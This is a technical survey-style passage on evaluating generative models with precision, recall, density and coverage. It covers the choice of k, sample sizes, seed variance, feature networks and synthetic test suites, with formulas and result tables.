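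The high scores in the lower rows are little help in detecting missing classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 10,000 photographs include only about ten per class. Once $k$ reaches 10, a typical ball must contain photographs from other classes, and a generated image from one of those classes can make the ball count as covered.

### The expected coverage of a perfect generator

The values in the coverage column match what a perfect generator would score, which Naeem and colleagues worked out with a colouring argument. This is a simpler explanation for them than any property of iMF-XL/2.

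Suppose that $N$ real samples and $M$ generated samples come from the same distribution. If we pick one real sample and rank the other $N-1$ real samples and all $M$ generated samples by their distance from it, every order of "real" and "generated" labels is equally likely.

The ball around the chosen sample reaches the $k$th blue sample. It contains no red sample only if the first $k$ samples in the list are all blue. The first is blue with probability $(N-1)/(M+N-1)$. If it is, the second is blue with probability $(N-2)/(M+N-2)$, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the real sample is uncovered, so

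$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}.$$

With large sets of equal size, each of the $k$ fractions is close to 1/2, so expected coverage approaches

$$1 - 2^{-k}.$$

The correct limit is $1 - 1/2^k$, which for $k = 5$ is $1 - 1/32$, or about 0.969. Naeem and colleagues use this limit when they choose $k$, but at least one text version of their paper prints it in the lemma as $1 - 1/(2k)$, which would give 0.90.

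For $k = 1$, 3, 5 and 10, the limit is 0.50, 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00, the same as the coverage of iMF-XL/2 to two decimal places. With these features and sample sizes, coverage therefore cannot distinguish iMF-XL/2 from a perfect generator at any $k$ in the sweep.

Density hardly changes with $k$ for a similar reason. If the distributions are identical, a generated sample lies in any particular real ball with probability $k/N$. Adding this up over the $N$ balls and dividing by $k$ gives an expected density of 1, whatever the value of $k$.

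The formula also shows both sides of the trade-off in the twelve-number example, where $N = M = 6$.

| $k$ | Expected coverage of a perfect generator | Coverage with the right-hand mode missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A perfect generator scores barely higher than one that misses half the data when $k = 1$, and is expected to score slightly lower when $k = 4$. Only $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ separate the two clearly.

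### Why recall has no such formula

For recall, the balls surround the generated samples. If the distributions are identical, a real sample lies in any one ball with probability $k/M$, by the same counting. But recall depends on the probability that the sample lies in at least one ball, and the overlap between balls depends on the data, so Naeem and colleagues found no simple expression for it. When they compared normally distributed samples in 64 dimensions with VGG-16 features of face photographs, coverage agreed with the formula for both datasets, but precision and recall differed considerably between them.

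We can use hubness to estimate the recall of a perfect generator. A real sample lies outside every generated ball exactly when it would appear in no other sample's list of $k$ nearest neighbours if we added it to the generated set. Such samples are called antihubs, so the expected recall of a perfect generator is 1 minus the share of antihubs. With the shares measured in *GICDM* for $k = 5$, a perfect generator would have a recall of about 0.80 for ImageNet photographs in Inception features, 0.90 for ImageNet photographs in DINOv2 features, and 0.69 for bedroom photographs in VGG-16 features. These figures are approximate because the share of antihubs can also change with the number of samples.

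### Sets of different sizes

When the sets are large but unequal, expected coverage for identical distributions approaches

$$1 - \left(1 + \frac{M}{N}\right)^{-k}.$$

The table gives this value for several ratios of generated to real samples. The same values apply to a single well-separated mode when the full sets are equal in size. For example, a mode that the generator produces at a tenth of the proper rate has 0.1 generated samples per real one.

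| Generated samples per real sample | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=70$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Drawing extra generated samples can hide a mode that the generator underproduces. Suppose a tester uses five generated samples for every real one, and the generator produces a mode at a tenth of its proper rate. The mode then has 0.5 generated samples per real one, so with $k = 5$ its coverage is 0.87, compared with 0.38 if the tester had used equal numbers of real and generated samples.

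If the available sets differ in size, *CADMA* suggests drawing several equal-sized subsamples and averaging the scores. The direction of the error is harder to predict for recall. Nishankar and colleagues warn that subsampling only one set can reverse the direction in which the score moves, as it did with their brain scans.

Scores can also vary with sample size when the real and generated sets are equally large. *PrITTI* (2025), which introduces a generator of 3D city scenes, compares evaluations with 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 real samples and equal numbers of generated ones. Precision fell as the sets grew, while recall stayed fairly stable. The paper suggests that denser sampling refines the estimated manifold without changing its overall extent. The fall in precision makes sense because the balls around real samples shrink and leave more imperfect scenes outside. A precision measured with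 1,000 samples is therefore not comparable with one measured with 10,000, even if $k$ is the same.

### The defaults in use

| Source | $k$ | Samples per set | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kynkäänniemi and colleagues | 3 | 50,000 | Scores rarely reached 0 or 1 in trials; the sample size follows the custom for FID |
| Naeem and colleagues | 5 | 10,000 | A perfect generator has an expected coverage above 0.95 |
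| *CADMA* | 70 | 25,000 in the CIFAR-10 tests | Scores were stable for $k$ between 40 and 80 |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe the choice of $k$ as a compromise between covering the whole manifold and overestimating its volume. They settled on $k = 3$ after trying several datasets and GANs, so the value rests on experience with images. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) cites their paper as the reason for using $k = 3$ with gene-expression data, but the original trials provide no evidence that this value suits such data.

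The choice of 5 has a clearer basis, since it is the smallest $k$ for which a perfect generator's coverage, $1 - 2^{-k}$, exceeds 0.95. This makes coverage easy to read, but it doesn't make it sensitive. When a generator produces a mode at half its real rate, the coverage of that mode drops by 0.17 with $k = 3$ and by only 0.10 with $k = 5$. A tester mainly concerned about neglected modes could reasonably choose 3 and accept that a perfect generator would score 0.88.

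Naeem and colleagues chose 10,000 samples so that the limit would be a good approximation and the computation would stay manageable. But the approximation is already good with 100 samples in each set, where the exact formula gives 0.971 for $k = 5$. Better reasons for using thousands of samples are to include enough examples of rare modes, keep the balls small, and make the scores precise.

The last column of the previous table shows that ordinary coverage with $k = 70$ would be useless for detecting neglected modes. Capacity-aware coverage can use larger balls because its one-to-one pairing prevents a few samples from covering a whole mode. It also needs larger balls, because small ones leave too few possible partners.

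*CADMA* uses a smaller $k$ of 20 for ImageNet, which is probably sensible because each set has only 25 images per class. With $k = 70$, a ball of full radius would include at least 46 real images from other classes, so images from those classes could stand in for a missing class.

### How much scores vary with the random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained SiT-B/2, an ImageNet generator, 25 times, each time with a different seed, which determined the network's initial weights, the order of the data and the noise added at each training step. They then drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, using a different sampling seed for each set, and scored all 250 sets against the same 50,000 photographs.

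| Measure | Average | Standard deviation when redrawing images | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 0.137 | 0.438 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.0044 | 0.0012 |
| Coverage | 0.224 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 |

The last column is based on the average of each network's ten scores. Retraining changed FID about three times as much as redrawing the images did, but redrawing changed recall far more than retraining did.

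A simple estimate of the variation treats each of $n$ real samples as an independent coin toss that comes up "covered" with probability $p$. The standard deviation of the score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 50{,}000$, this binomial estimate is 0.0021 for recall and 0.0019 for coverage. The observed variation was 2.11 times the estimate for recall and 0.84 times for coverage.

Dufour and colleagues attribute the difference to where the balls are centred. For coverage, the balls surround the real photographs, so they stay the same when the tester redraws the generated images. For recall, the balls surround the generated images, so every ball changes with each new set. When a large ball moves, many real photographs can become covered or uncovered together, so they do not behave like 50,000 independent coin tosses. Coverage can vary even less than the binomial estimate because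 the generator almost always produces something near some real photographs and almost never does near others, so the outcome for those photographs hardly varies.

The explanation fits recall and coverage, but the result for precision casts doubt on it. Precision's balls also stay fixed, so its variation should equal the binomial estimate if the generated images are independent draws, but it was 1.27 times as large. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference over 250 evaluations, so something besides moving balls may add to the variation.

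The table also shows no sign that the networks really differ in recall. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard deviation due to redrawing from 0.0044 to 0.0014, which is still more than the 0.0012 observed between networks. The network with the highest recall probably scored highest by chance. For coverage, averaging reduces the variation from redrawing to 0.0005, well below the 0.0018 between networks, so the networks do differ in coverage.

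The right error bar depends on the claim. For a claim about one trained model, a tester should redraw the images several times. The 95% interval for this model's recall is about ±0.009 from one draw and ±0.003 from the average of ten draws. With one draw from each of two such models, we should treat a difference in recall as real only if it exceeds about 0.012.

A claim about a training method requires retraining, because redrawing images from one network cannot show how other networks would score. If $T$ is the number of trained networks and $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation between their average scores, Dufour and colleagues give a 95% interval of

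$$\pm\,\frac{1.96\,\sigma_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

For coverage, the interval is ±0.0034 with one network and ±0.0015 with five. For recall, the same formula gives an interval that is too narrow if the tester draws only one set from each network, because most of the variation comes from the draw.

These figures apply to one model with 50,000 images. With 500 images, the binomial estimate for the same recall is 0.021, ten times as large. The figures also leave out the variation from choosing different real photographs. Both sources of variation can still be small next to the effect of $k$. In the sweep, changing $k$ from 3 to 5 raised recall by 0.10, more than twenty times the standard deviation that Dufour and colleagues measured.

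### Held-out real data as a ceiling

There is no formula for the recall of a perfect generator, but a tester can measure it by using real samples in place of generated ones. Vashist and colleagues did this with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The table compares these photographs with the 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, using Inception features and $k = 1$ for both.

| Set scored | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
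|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.51 | 0.52 | 10.59 | 10.57 |
| iMF-XL/2 images | 0.52 | 0.44 | 10.50 | 10.65 |

With $k = 1$, the model's recall was 0.44, about 85% of the 0.52 that real photographs scored. Since real photographs also scored far below 1, a recall of 0.44 doesn't by itself show that the model misses more than half of the data. The gap nearly disappears with $k = 3$, where the model scored 0.70 and a set of 50,000 real photographs scored 0.71. Coverage showed no gap at any $k$, so a tester who relied on coverage, or on recall with the usual $k = 3$, could have missed the possible shortfall seen with $k = 1$.

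The generated images also had better precision and Chamfer-Fidelity than the real photographs, although they cannot be more realistic than real ones. These differences are small, but Salvy and colleagues found that, without its cap, the Clipped Density of DiT-XL/2 with guidance was significantly above 1, the level that represents real data. They explain that the model favoured dense regions of the data and avoided sparse ones. A score above that of real data can therefore be a sign of lost variety.

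The held-out samples must not overlap with the reference set, because an identical copy is at distance zero and always counts as a match. Near-copies, such as neighbouring frames of a video or several scans of one patient, would also inflate the ceiling. Clipped Coverage has a ceiling built in through its calibration, but a held-out set is still useful for checking that the two halves of the real data are alike.

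### A procedure for choosing and reporting

1. **Fix $k$ before scoring any model.** For coverage, 3 or 5 is reasonable if every mode of interest has many more real samples than that. If some modes are too small, the remedy is more real data, or a separate test for those modes.

2. **Use equal sets, with the same size for every model.** Someone with 20,000 real images could use 10,000 as the reference, hold out the other 10,000, and generate 10,000 from each model.

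3. **Score the held-out images in place of generated ones.** Their coverage should be close to $1 - 2^{-k}$. A clear departure from that value points to duplicates, a mistake in the code or a difference between the two halves, and the tester should find the cause before scoring any model.

4. **Repeat the whole calculation.** Use several sampling seeds for each model and several random splits of the real data, and retrain the models if the claim is about a training method. Report the number of repetitions of each kind alongside the error bars.

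5. **Plot the scores against $k$.** Show each model and the held-out data for values such as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with the chosen $k$ marked. If two models change places as $k$ changes, the measure does not support a firm ranking. If all the curves lie on the held-out curve, the test cannot detect a difference with those features and that many samples.

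## How much does the choice of features decide the result?

Every ball and distance in the previous sections depends only on feature vectors, not the images. If the generated vectors have the same distribution as the real ones, the generator scores as well as a perfect one, even if its images differ from real images in ways the feature network discards.

Suppose the real samples 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 each come in red and blue, and the network's only feature is the number. A generator that produces all six numbers, but only in red, has a recall and a coverage of 1. It misses the blue half of the data, and no choice of $k$ or sample size would reveal this. A network may also make the opposite error and place two equally varied sets far apart because it responds strongly to something trivial, such as compression marks.

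### What each network learned to tell apart

VGG-16 and Inception-v3 both learned to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes, so they may lose any difference between images that does not help identify the class. Other networks learn without class labels. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) mapped which parts of an image most affect the Fréchet distance (the formula behind FID) when it uses features from each of several networks.

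| Network | Training task | Parts of the image with most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Name the ImageNet class | Often outside the face in portraits; a single object in bedrooms |
| CLIP | Match photographs with their captions | The main objects, or the eyes and lips |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | Textures and shapes across the image |
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different views of an unlabelled photograph | The overall layout, together with the main objects |

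A face generator could therefore lose variety in the faces themselves with little effect on a score based on Inception features. A network with random weights has no learned bias towards any set of classes. Its features still depend on the image, because its layers combine neighbouring pixels in fixed but arbitrary ways.

### Agreement with human judgement

Stein and colleagues collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants to find out which features match human perception. Participants saw either a training image or an image from one of 41 generators, trained on four datasets, and decided whether it was real. Each generator's score was the share of images that participants classified wrongly.

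On the three datasets with larger images, no common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with this score. FID often rated GANs above diffusion models whose images fooled people more often. Fréchet distances based on DINOv2, CLIP or MAE matched human judgments much better. Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception in all image metrics, preferably with DINOv2.

However, the participants judged realism rather than variety. Even in feature spaces where the Fréchet distance matched their judgments, high precision did not consistently correspond to convincing images, and recall reflected more than diversity. The study is good evidence for using DINOv2 in a Fréchet distance, but it does not establish that recall or coverage detects more missing modes in DINOv2 features than in Inception features.

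In one comparison, Stein and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures with DiT-XL/2 at two guidance strengths. Raising the strength from the usual 1.5 to 4 made the pictures within each class visibly more alike. They scored both sets with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set from how similar the items are. Stronger guidance lowered the score within classes with every network, but raised it with almost every network when they scored all classes together. The way of measuring variety mattered more than the choice of network, as it did for the brain scans, where recall rose in all twelve layers as images were removed.

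### Partial adoption of DINOv2

Three years later, many researchers use DINOv2 for the Fréchet distance but not for recall. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) both add a Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features, but compute precision and recall in Inception features, using the evaluation set-up released with ADM. Dufour and colleagues split the metrics the same way in their study of random seeds. *CADMA* and the ImageNet benchmark by Vashist and colleagues, however, use DINOv2 for coverage or recall as well.

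Scores from the two feature spaces can't be compared directly. For iMF-XL/2 with $k = 1$, Vashist and colleagues report a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.44 in Inception features, but 0.20 and 0.33 in DINOv2 features. The DINOv2 evaluation also used ten times as many images, so the change of network may not explain the whole difference. Comparing recall across papers therefore requires checking the feature network as well as $k$ and the sample sizes.

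### Generators trained on the features that score them

The choice of network matters even more when developers also use the scoring features to train the generator. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a one-step ImageNet generator, each to reduce the Fréchet distance in a different network's features, and then scored every copy in several feature spaces. The table shows each distance divided by that of real validation photographs, so 1 matches real data and lower is better. SigLIP2, like CLIP, learned from images and text.

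| Features used for fine-tuning | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 14.44 | 13.19 |

The generator tuned on Inception produces images that are closer to the training data than real photographs are when measured in Inception features, but 26 times as far away as real photographs when measured in SigLIP2 features. Tuning on DINOv2 made the Inception score worse and the other three better. People comparing images in pairs still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator in the study.

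A generator can also score well in DINOv2 features while still producing visibly flawed images. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to match DINOv2 features alone. Its distance from the real data in those features fell from 1.81 to 1.01, where real validation images score 1.00. Its lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but its typewriters still had implausible key layouts. *AdvFD* (2026) calls the general problem "Fréchet hacking", where scores improve quickly in the features used for training and much more slowly in others.

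These are Fréchet distances, but the choice of features may affect recall too. Yang and colleagues also tuned larger generators on a combination of SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features and reported the generators' recall, presumably measured in the usual Inception features. Vashist and colleagues scored the same types of generator in DINOv2 features.

| Generator | Recall, Yang and colleagues | Recall, Vashist and colleagues |
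|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| pMF-H after tuning | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| JiT-H, many steps | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| JiT-H after tuning, one step | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Tuning increased the diversity of JiT-H according to the first evaluation, but reduced its recall by more than a quarter according to the second. The evaluations also differ in sample size, which would shift the scores but is less likely to reverse their order. The DINOv2 result is more trustworthy because DINOv2 was not among the networks used for tuning. However, Chamfer-Coverage in the same DINOv2 features improved slightly, from 52.65 to 52.51, so the loss of variety is not certain.

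*Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trains its generators with several feature networks, including DINOv3, so it uses CLIP as an independent check and treats DINOv2 as a close relative of a training network. A version trained without any feature network had a recall of 0.00 and a coverage of 0.01 in CLIP features, which indicates almost total collapse. Its precision and density in DINOv2 features were high because its samples crowded into a few realistic modes, so those two scores alone would have made it look like a good model.

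### Digits and spoken words

Naeem and colleagues compared a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which gives 4,096 features, with a VGG-16 that had random weights and only 64 features. On StyleGAN faces, the two gave similar trends as truncation varied. Sykes and colleagues also got very similar results from a random VGG, an ImageNet-trained VGG and DINOv2. Training on ImageNet may therefore matter less for ordinary photographs than its wide use suggests. The trained networks were all trained on photographs, however, so their features may suit other data poorly.

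The trained and random networks gave different results on other data. Handwritten digits from a GAN trained on MNIST looked good, but their density was only 0.047 with the trained network, compared with 0.491 with the random one. Naeem and colleagues also tested WaveGAN, which generates sound, on recordings of people saying the words "zero" to "nine". They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time.

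| Features for the speech data | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Random VGG-16 with 64 features | 0.572 | 0.653 |

Naeem and colleagues call the first pair a severe underestimate and the second more sensible, because the generated recordings, though not very realistic, cover diverse digit words. They don't report how often each word occurs. Variety of words is also only part of the variety in speech, since a generator could produce all ten digit words in the same voice.

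The low coverage may also be correct. If every generated recording has an audible fault and the trained network responds to it, few of the balls around real recordings will contain a generated one. The low score would then reflect poor fidelity, and the random network might give a higher score because it responds less to the fault.

A higher score is not evidence of better features. If a network assigned every recording a random vector regardless of its content, the real and generated vectors would have the same distribution. With $k = 5$ and large sets of equal size, coverage would then be about 0.97 for any generator, even one that only ever said "four". Held-out real recordings would also score about 0.97, so comparing the generator with them would not reveal the problem.

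A test showing that the random network responds to a known loss of modes would justify the second pair. Naeem and colleagues showed this for digits with a mode-dropping test on MNIST that used random features, but they did not report the same test for speech. The two networks also differ in both size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random weights.

### Particle jets

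Physicists can choose features without a neural network, because they already know which quantities matter to them. Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, studied jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce after a collision. They described each jet by 36 energy flow polynomials, which summarise how its energy is distributed among its particles. For comparison, they used activations from ParticleNet, a network that classifies jets.

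In one test, a set of simulated jets was altered in known ways and compared with the original. One change removed the tail of the mass distribution, which is a real loss of variety. Another blurred the measured direction and momentum of every particle.

| Change | Recall with polynomials | Recall with ParticleNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |
| Tail of the masses removed | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
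| Particles blurred | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.014 ± 0.009 |

Recall did not detect the missing tail in either feature space. The features contained the necessary information, because a Fréchet distance based on the same polynomials rose from 0.08 to 2.4 thousandths, far beyond its margin of error. Kansal and colleagues attribute recall's weakness to the difficulty of estimating a manifold in many dimensions. The size of the tail probably matters too, since a loss that affects few jets would change recall by less than its uncertainty of 0.1.

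Recall can depend heavily on the choice of features. Blurring the jets made them less accurate but did not remove any kind of jet. Even so, recall measured with ParticleNet features fell almost to zero, as it would if a generator had collapsed completely, while recall measured with the polynomials hardly changed.

In an easier test with a two-dimensional normal distribution, recall did detect a loss of diversity, falling from 0.997 to 0.58 when Kansal and colleagues divided the variances by ten. Coverage fell from 0.946 to 0.367, but it also fell to 0.580 when they multiplied the variances by ten, which should not reduce diversity. They therefore did not try coverage on the jets.

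### Gene expression in single cells

When the samples are cells, the features can be the measurements themselves. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* describes each cell by the activity of its highly variable genes, the ones that differ most between cells, and one set of experiments used the top 2,000. The table shows part of the results for a dataset in which researchers had switched off individual genes. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the generated cells would have to move to match the real ones, so lower is better. The table includes one of the two versions of scLDM, the paper's own model.

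| Model | Wasserstein distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellFlow | 10.68 | 0.943 | 0.067 |
| CPA | 11.51 | 0.939 | 0.000 |
| scLDM | 11.55 | 0.667 | 0.580 |

CellFlow has the best Wasserstein distance of the three, but its recall suggests a serious lack of variety, which the distance does not reveal. These comparisons are between trained models, so nobody knew beforehand what each had lost. CPA's pattern would fit a model that omits whole groups of cells. It would also fit one that produces a near-average cell for every group, because the generated cells would then lie close together and have very small balls.

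Selecting variable genes can also hide the loss of a rare cell type. A gene that is active only in that cell type may vary little across the whole dataset and so be excluded. If the remaining genes do not distinguish the cell type from others, a generator can omit it without lowering recall.

### Tables and text

A table of patient records needs no network to extract features, but scaling its columns has the same effect as choosing features. Suppose the records have fifty numerical columns, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and one column for a disease that affects 1% of patients. If the columns are independent, two random patients without the disease are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 10$ apart. If the disease column contains 0 or 1, a patient with the disease is typically $\sqrt{100 + 1} \approx 10.05$ from one without it, so a generator could omit patients with the disease with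 almost no effect on the distances. If we also scale the disease column to a standard deviation of 1, the gap between its two values becomes $1/\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$, and the distance rises to about 14.2, which makes the omission much easier to detect. The right scaling depends on how much the disease matters to the people who will use the records.

For text, the features can be vectors that a language model computes from each passage. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2024) applied the two measures to large language models and found a trade-off between quality and diversity, particularly after fine-tuning on instructions or human feedback. This trade-off is plausible, but the true loss of variety in such a model is unknown, so the result cannot validate the features. Vectors that mainly reflect a passage's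 topic would not reveal that every story has the same plot or sentence rhythm, and vectors that mainly reflect style could miss a narrowing of topics.

### Removing a known class

Before scoring any generator, a tester can check whether a set of features is suitable by taking labelled real data, deleting one class from half of it, and seeing whether the score falls.

1. Split the real data at random into a reference set and a stand-in for generated data, and compute the score.
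2. Remove one class from the stand-in and replace it with further real samples from the other classes, so that the total stays the same.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat with other classes and other random splits.

For coverage, we can calculate how far the score should fall. If the removed class makes up a share $c$ of the data and lies well apart from the others in feature space, and the two sets are large and equal, expected coverage is

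$$(1-c)\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{-k}\right].$$

| Share removed | Coverage if the features separate the class ($k=5$) | Coverage if the features do not reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.960 | 0.969 |
| 10% | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| 50% | 0.498 | 0.969 |

An observed value between the two columns means that other classes partly substitute for the missing one. The fall also has to exceed the variation between random splits, which makes small classes hard to test. There is no such formula for recall, but recall should fall roughly in proportion to the share removed if the classes are separate. In the ImageNet test by Vashist and colleagues, which used Inception features, leaving out half the classes lowered recall by only about a fifth.

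With some features, recall can fail to detect missing classes. *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic* (Niedermeier, Mordido and Meinel, 2020) used half of a dataset's classes as the real set, then replaced those classes one by one in the comparison set with classes from the other half. With VGG-16 features, recall did not reflect the loss on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and on CIFAR-10 it rose when none of the original classes remained. VGG-16 may not be the only cause. The real images came from the training collections and the comparison images from the much smaller test collections, which may have made the balls around the comparison images unusually large. The paper's new measure responded on every dataset, but it used Inception features, so the experiment does not show whether the measure or the network made the difference.

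Removing an ImageNet class is an easy test for VGG-16 and Inception-v3, because they were trained to separate those classes. The tester should therefore also remove something the network was not trained to recognize. With faces, this could be everyone who wears glasses, and with speech, all the recordings by women, which would test for variety of voices as well as words. If removing the people with glasses leaves the score unchanged, even a perfect score doesn't show whether a generator can produce glasses. A second control should change something unimportant, such as the file compression, without removing any kind of sample. If the score falls as much as it did when a class was missing, a generator's low score could mean either that kinds of sample are missing or that the samples differ in some unimportant way.

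## Which measures pass tests where the right answer is known?

Deleting a known class tests the features, but to test the measures, we need data whose correct score we can work out beforehand. Räisä and colleagues turned failures reported separately in earlier papers into small experiments on artificial data, added some experiments of their own, and tested twelve measures on all of them. They concluded that every current measure of fidelity or diversity is flawed.

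### Six requirements and twelve measures

They began with six things that a good measure should do:

1. Serve a purpose, such as giving interpretable information about how the generated data differ from the real data.
2. Have few hyperparameters (settings that the tester must choose), with clear effects.
3. Need no more real data than the tester has. They set the limit at 1,000 samples, because 55% of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, were larger than that in January 2025.
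4. Have clear lower and upper bounds.
5. Stay the same under changes that do not affect quality, such as a change of units.
6. Run in reasonable time.

Räisä and colleagues tested six diversity measures (recall, coverage, integrated β-recall, Recall Cover, symmetric recall and probabilistic recall), each with its companion fidelity measure. They left out precision-recall curves because they wanted single numbers. They also left out TopP&R, which estimates supports from a density, because it was too slow. One evaluation with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in a plane had not finished after 30 minutes on a laptop, while precision, recall, density and coverage together took less than 0.1 seconds. The suite therefore doesn't show whether TopP&R is accurate.

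### The checks

There are fifteen checks, some of which are variants of one another.

| Check | Real and generated data | Correct diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted Gaussians, with and without an outlier | Two normal distributions, one moving past the other | 1 when they coincide, 0 at both ends |
| Unequal spread | Same centre, but the generated spread goes from far too small to far too large | Rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 or falls |
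| Mode dropping, sequential and simultaneous | Ten real modes; the generator loses nine of them | Starts at 1 and falls |
| Dropping and invention | Five real modes; the generator has one to ten, the last five invented | Rises to 1 at five modes and stays there |
| One broad component | Two real modes move apart; one wide generated mode spans both | Starts at 1, then stays or falls |
| Overlapping cubes, varying both sample sizes or only the generated one | Two evenly filled cubes that share a fifth of their volume | 0.2 |
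| Sphere surfaces | Two spheres with the same centre | 1 when the radii are equal, 0 at both ends |
| Sphere against torus | A solid ball inside a ring that does not touch it | 0 |
| Tabular data: heavy tail | Shifted Gaussians plus an identical column with some enormous values | As for shifted Gaussians |
| Tabular data: rounding | One set rounded to whole numbers, the other not | 0 if the rounded set is generated; 0 or 1 if it is real |
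| One differing column, with a rescaled column or up to 1,000 identical ones | Means 6 standard deviations apart in one column | 0 |

A program decides whether a measure passes by averaging ten repetitions and comparing the resulting curve with fixed criteria. Where the correct score is a definite number, the average must be within 0.05 of it. A score that should fall must end at least 0.2 below its starting value, and neither end may be more than 0.1 from the curve's extremes. A score that should stay level may vary by at most 0.05. Many of the checks run in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a measure must pass in all three to meet the criterion.

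Sometimes both a high and a low score are defensible. For example, if the generated data is spread far too widely, it covers all the real data but puts few samples in any part of it. Räisä and colleagues accept either a high or a low score in that case, provided that the measure gives the same kind of score in every variation of the test.

### Direction and scale

The checks yield 30 criteria. Fourteen concern purpose, and most of these test direction, meaning whether the score rises, falls or stays level when it should. Thirteen concern bounds and test scale, meaning whether the score gets close to 0 or 1 when it should. The other three concern hyperparameters, the amount of data, and invariance. Counting the passes in the published results gives these totals:

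| Measure | Purpose (of 14) | Bounds (of 13) | Other (of 3) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| Recall Cover | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| Probabilistic recall | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Recall | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated β-recall | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Symmetric recall | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Density, a fidelity measure, passed 18, the most of all twelve, so every measure failed at least 40% of the criteria.

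The total number of passes is a poor guide for ranking models, because a measure with the wrong scale can still put two models in the right order. Coverage and Recall Cover have the highest totals because they do well on scale, whereas probabilistic recall has the most passes for purpose. In the mode-dropping checks, the scale criterion for diversity requires only a score of at least 0.95 at the starting point, where the generator is perfect. Recall fails this criterion in 64 dimensions, but held-out real data can provide the missing reference point. No similar correction works for a measure whose score rises when variety is lost.

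### Which measures detect lost modes

The next table covers the checks closest to mode collapse. "Direction" or "scale" means the measure passed only that criterion. The last row comes from Salvy and colleagues, who later ran the same tests on their own measure, Clipped Coverage.

| Measure | Sequential dropping | Simultaneous dropping | Dropping and invention | One broad component | Unequal spread |
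|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Direction | Neither | Both | Neither | Direction |
| Coverage | Both | Both | Neither | Scale | Neither |
| Integrated β-recall | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Direction |
| Recall Cover | Scale | Both | Neither | Scale | Neither |
| Symmetric recall | Direction | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Probabilistic recall | Direction | Direction | Direction | Neither | Direction |
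| Clipped Coverage | Both | Both | Neither | Direction | Neither |

Of the original six measures, only probabilistic recall moves in the right direction in all three checks where modes disappear or appear. It fails on scale in all three, so it can be used to rank two generators by how much they have lost, but its value can't be read as the share of modes missing. Only coverage passes both dropping checks on both direction and scale. It fails when the spread is unequal, which matches its known weakness on output that contracts towards the middle of the data.

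Integrated β-recall fails every check with more than one mode. It did better in the test by Alaa and colleagues, where it declined as zeros replaced the other digits. It probably fails the multi-mode checks because it uses a single sphere, drawn around the average of several separate modes.

Räisä and colleagues call the check with one broad component "mode collapse", but the generator's output is wider than the data and fills the gap between the two modes. That is nearly the opposite of mode collapse as defined here, so failing this check is weak evidence that a measure misses a loss of variety.

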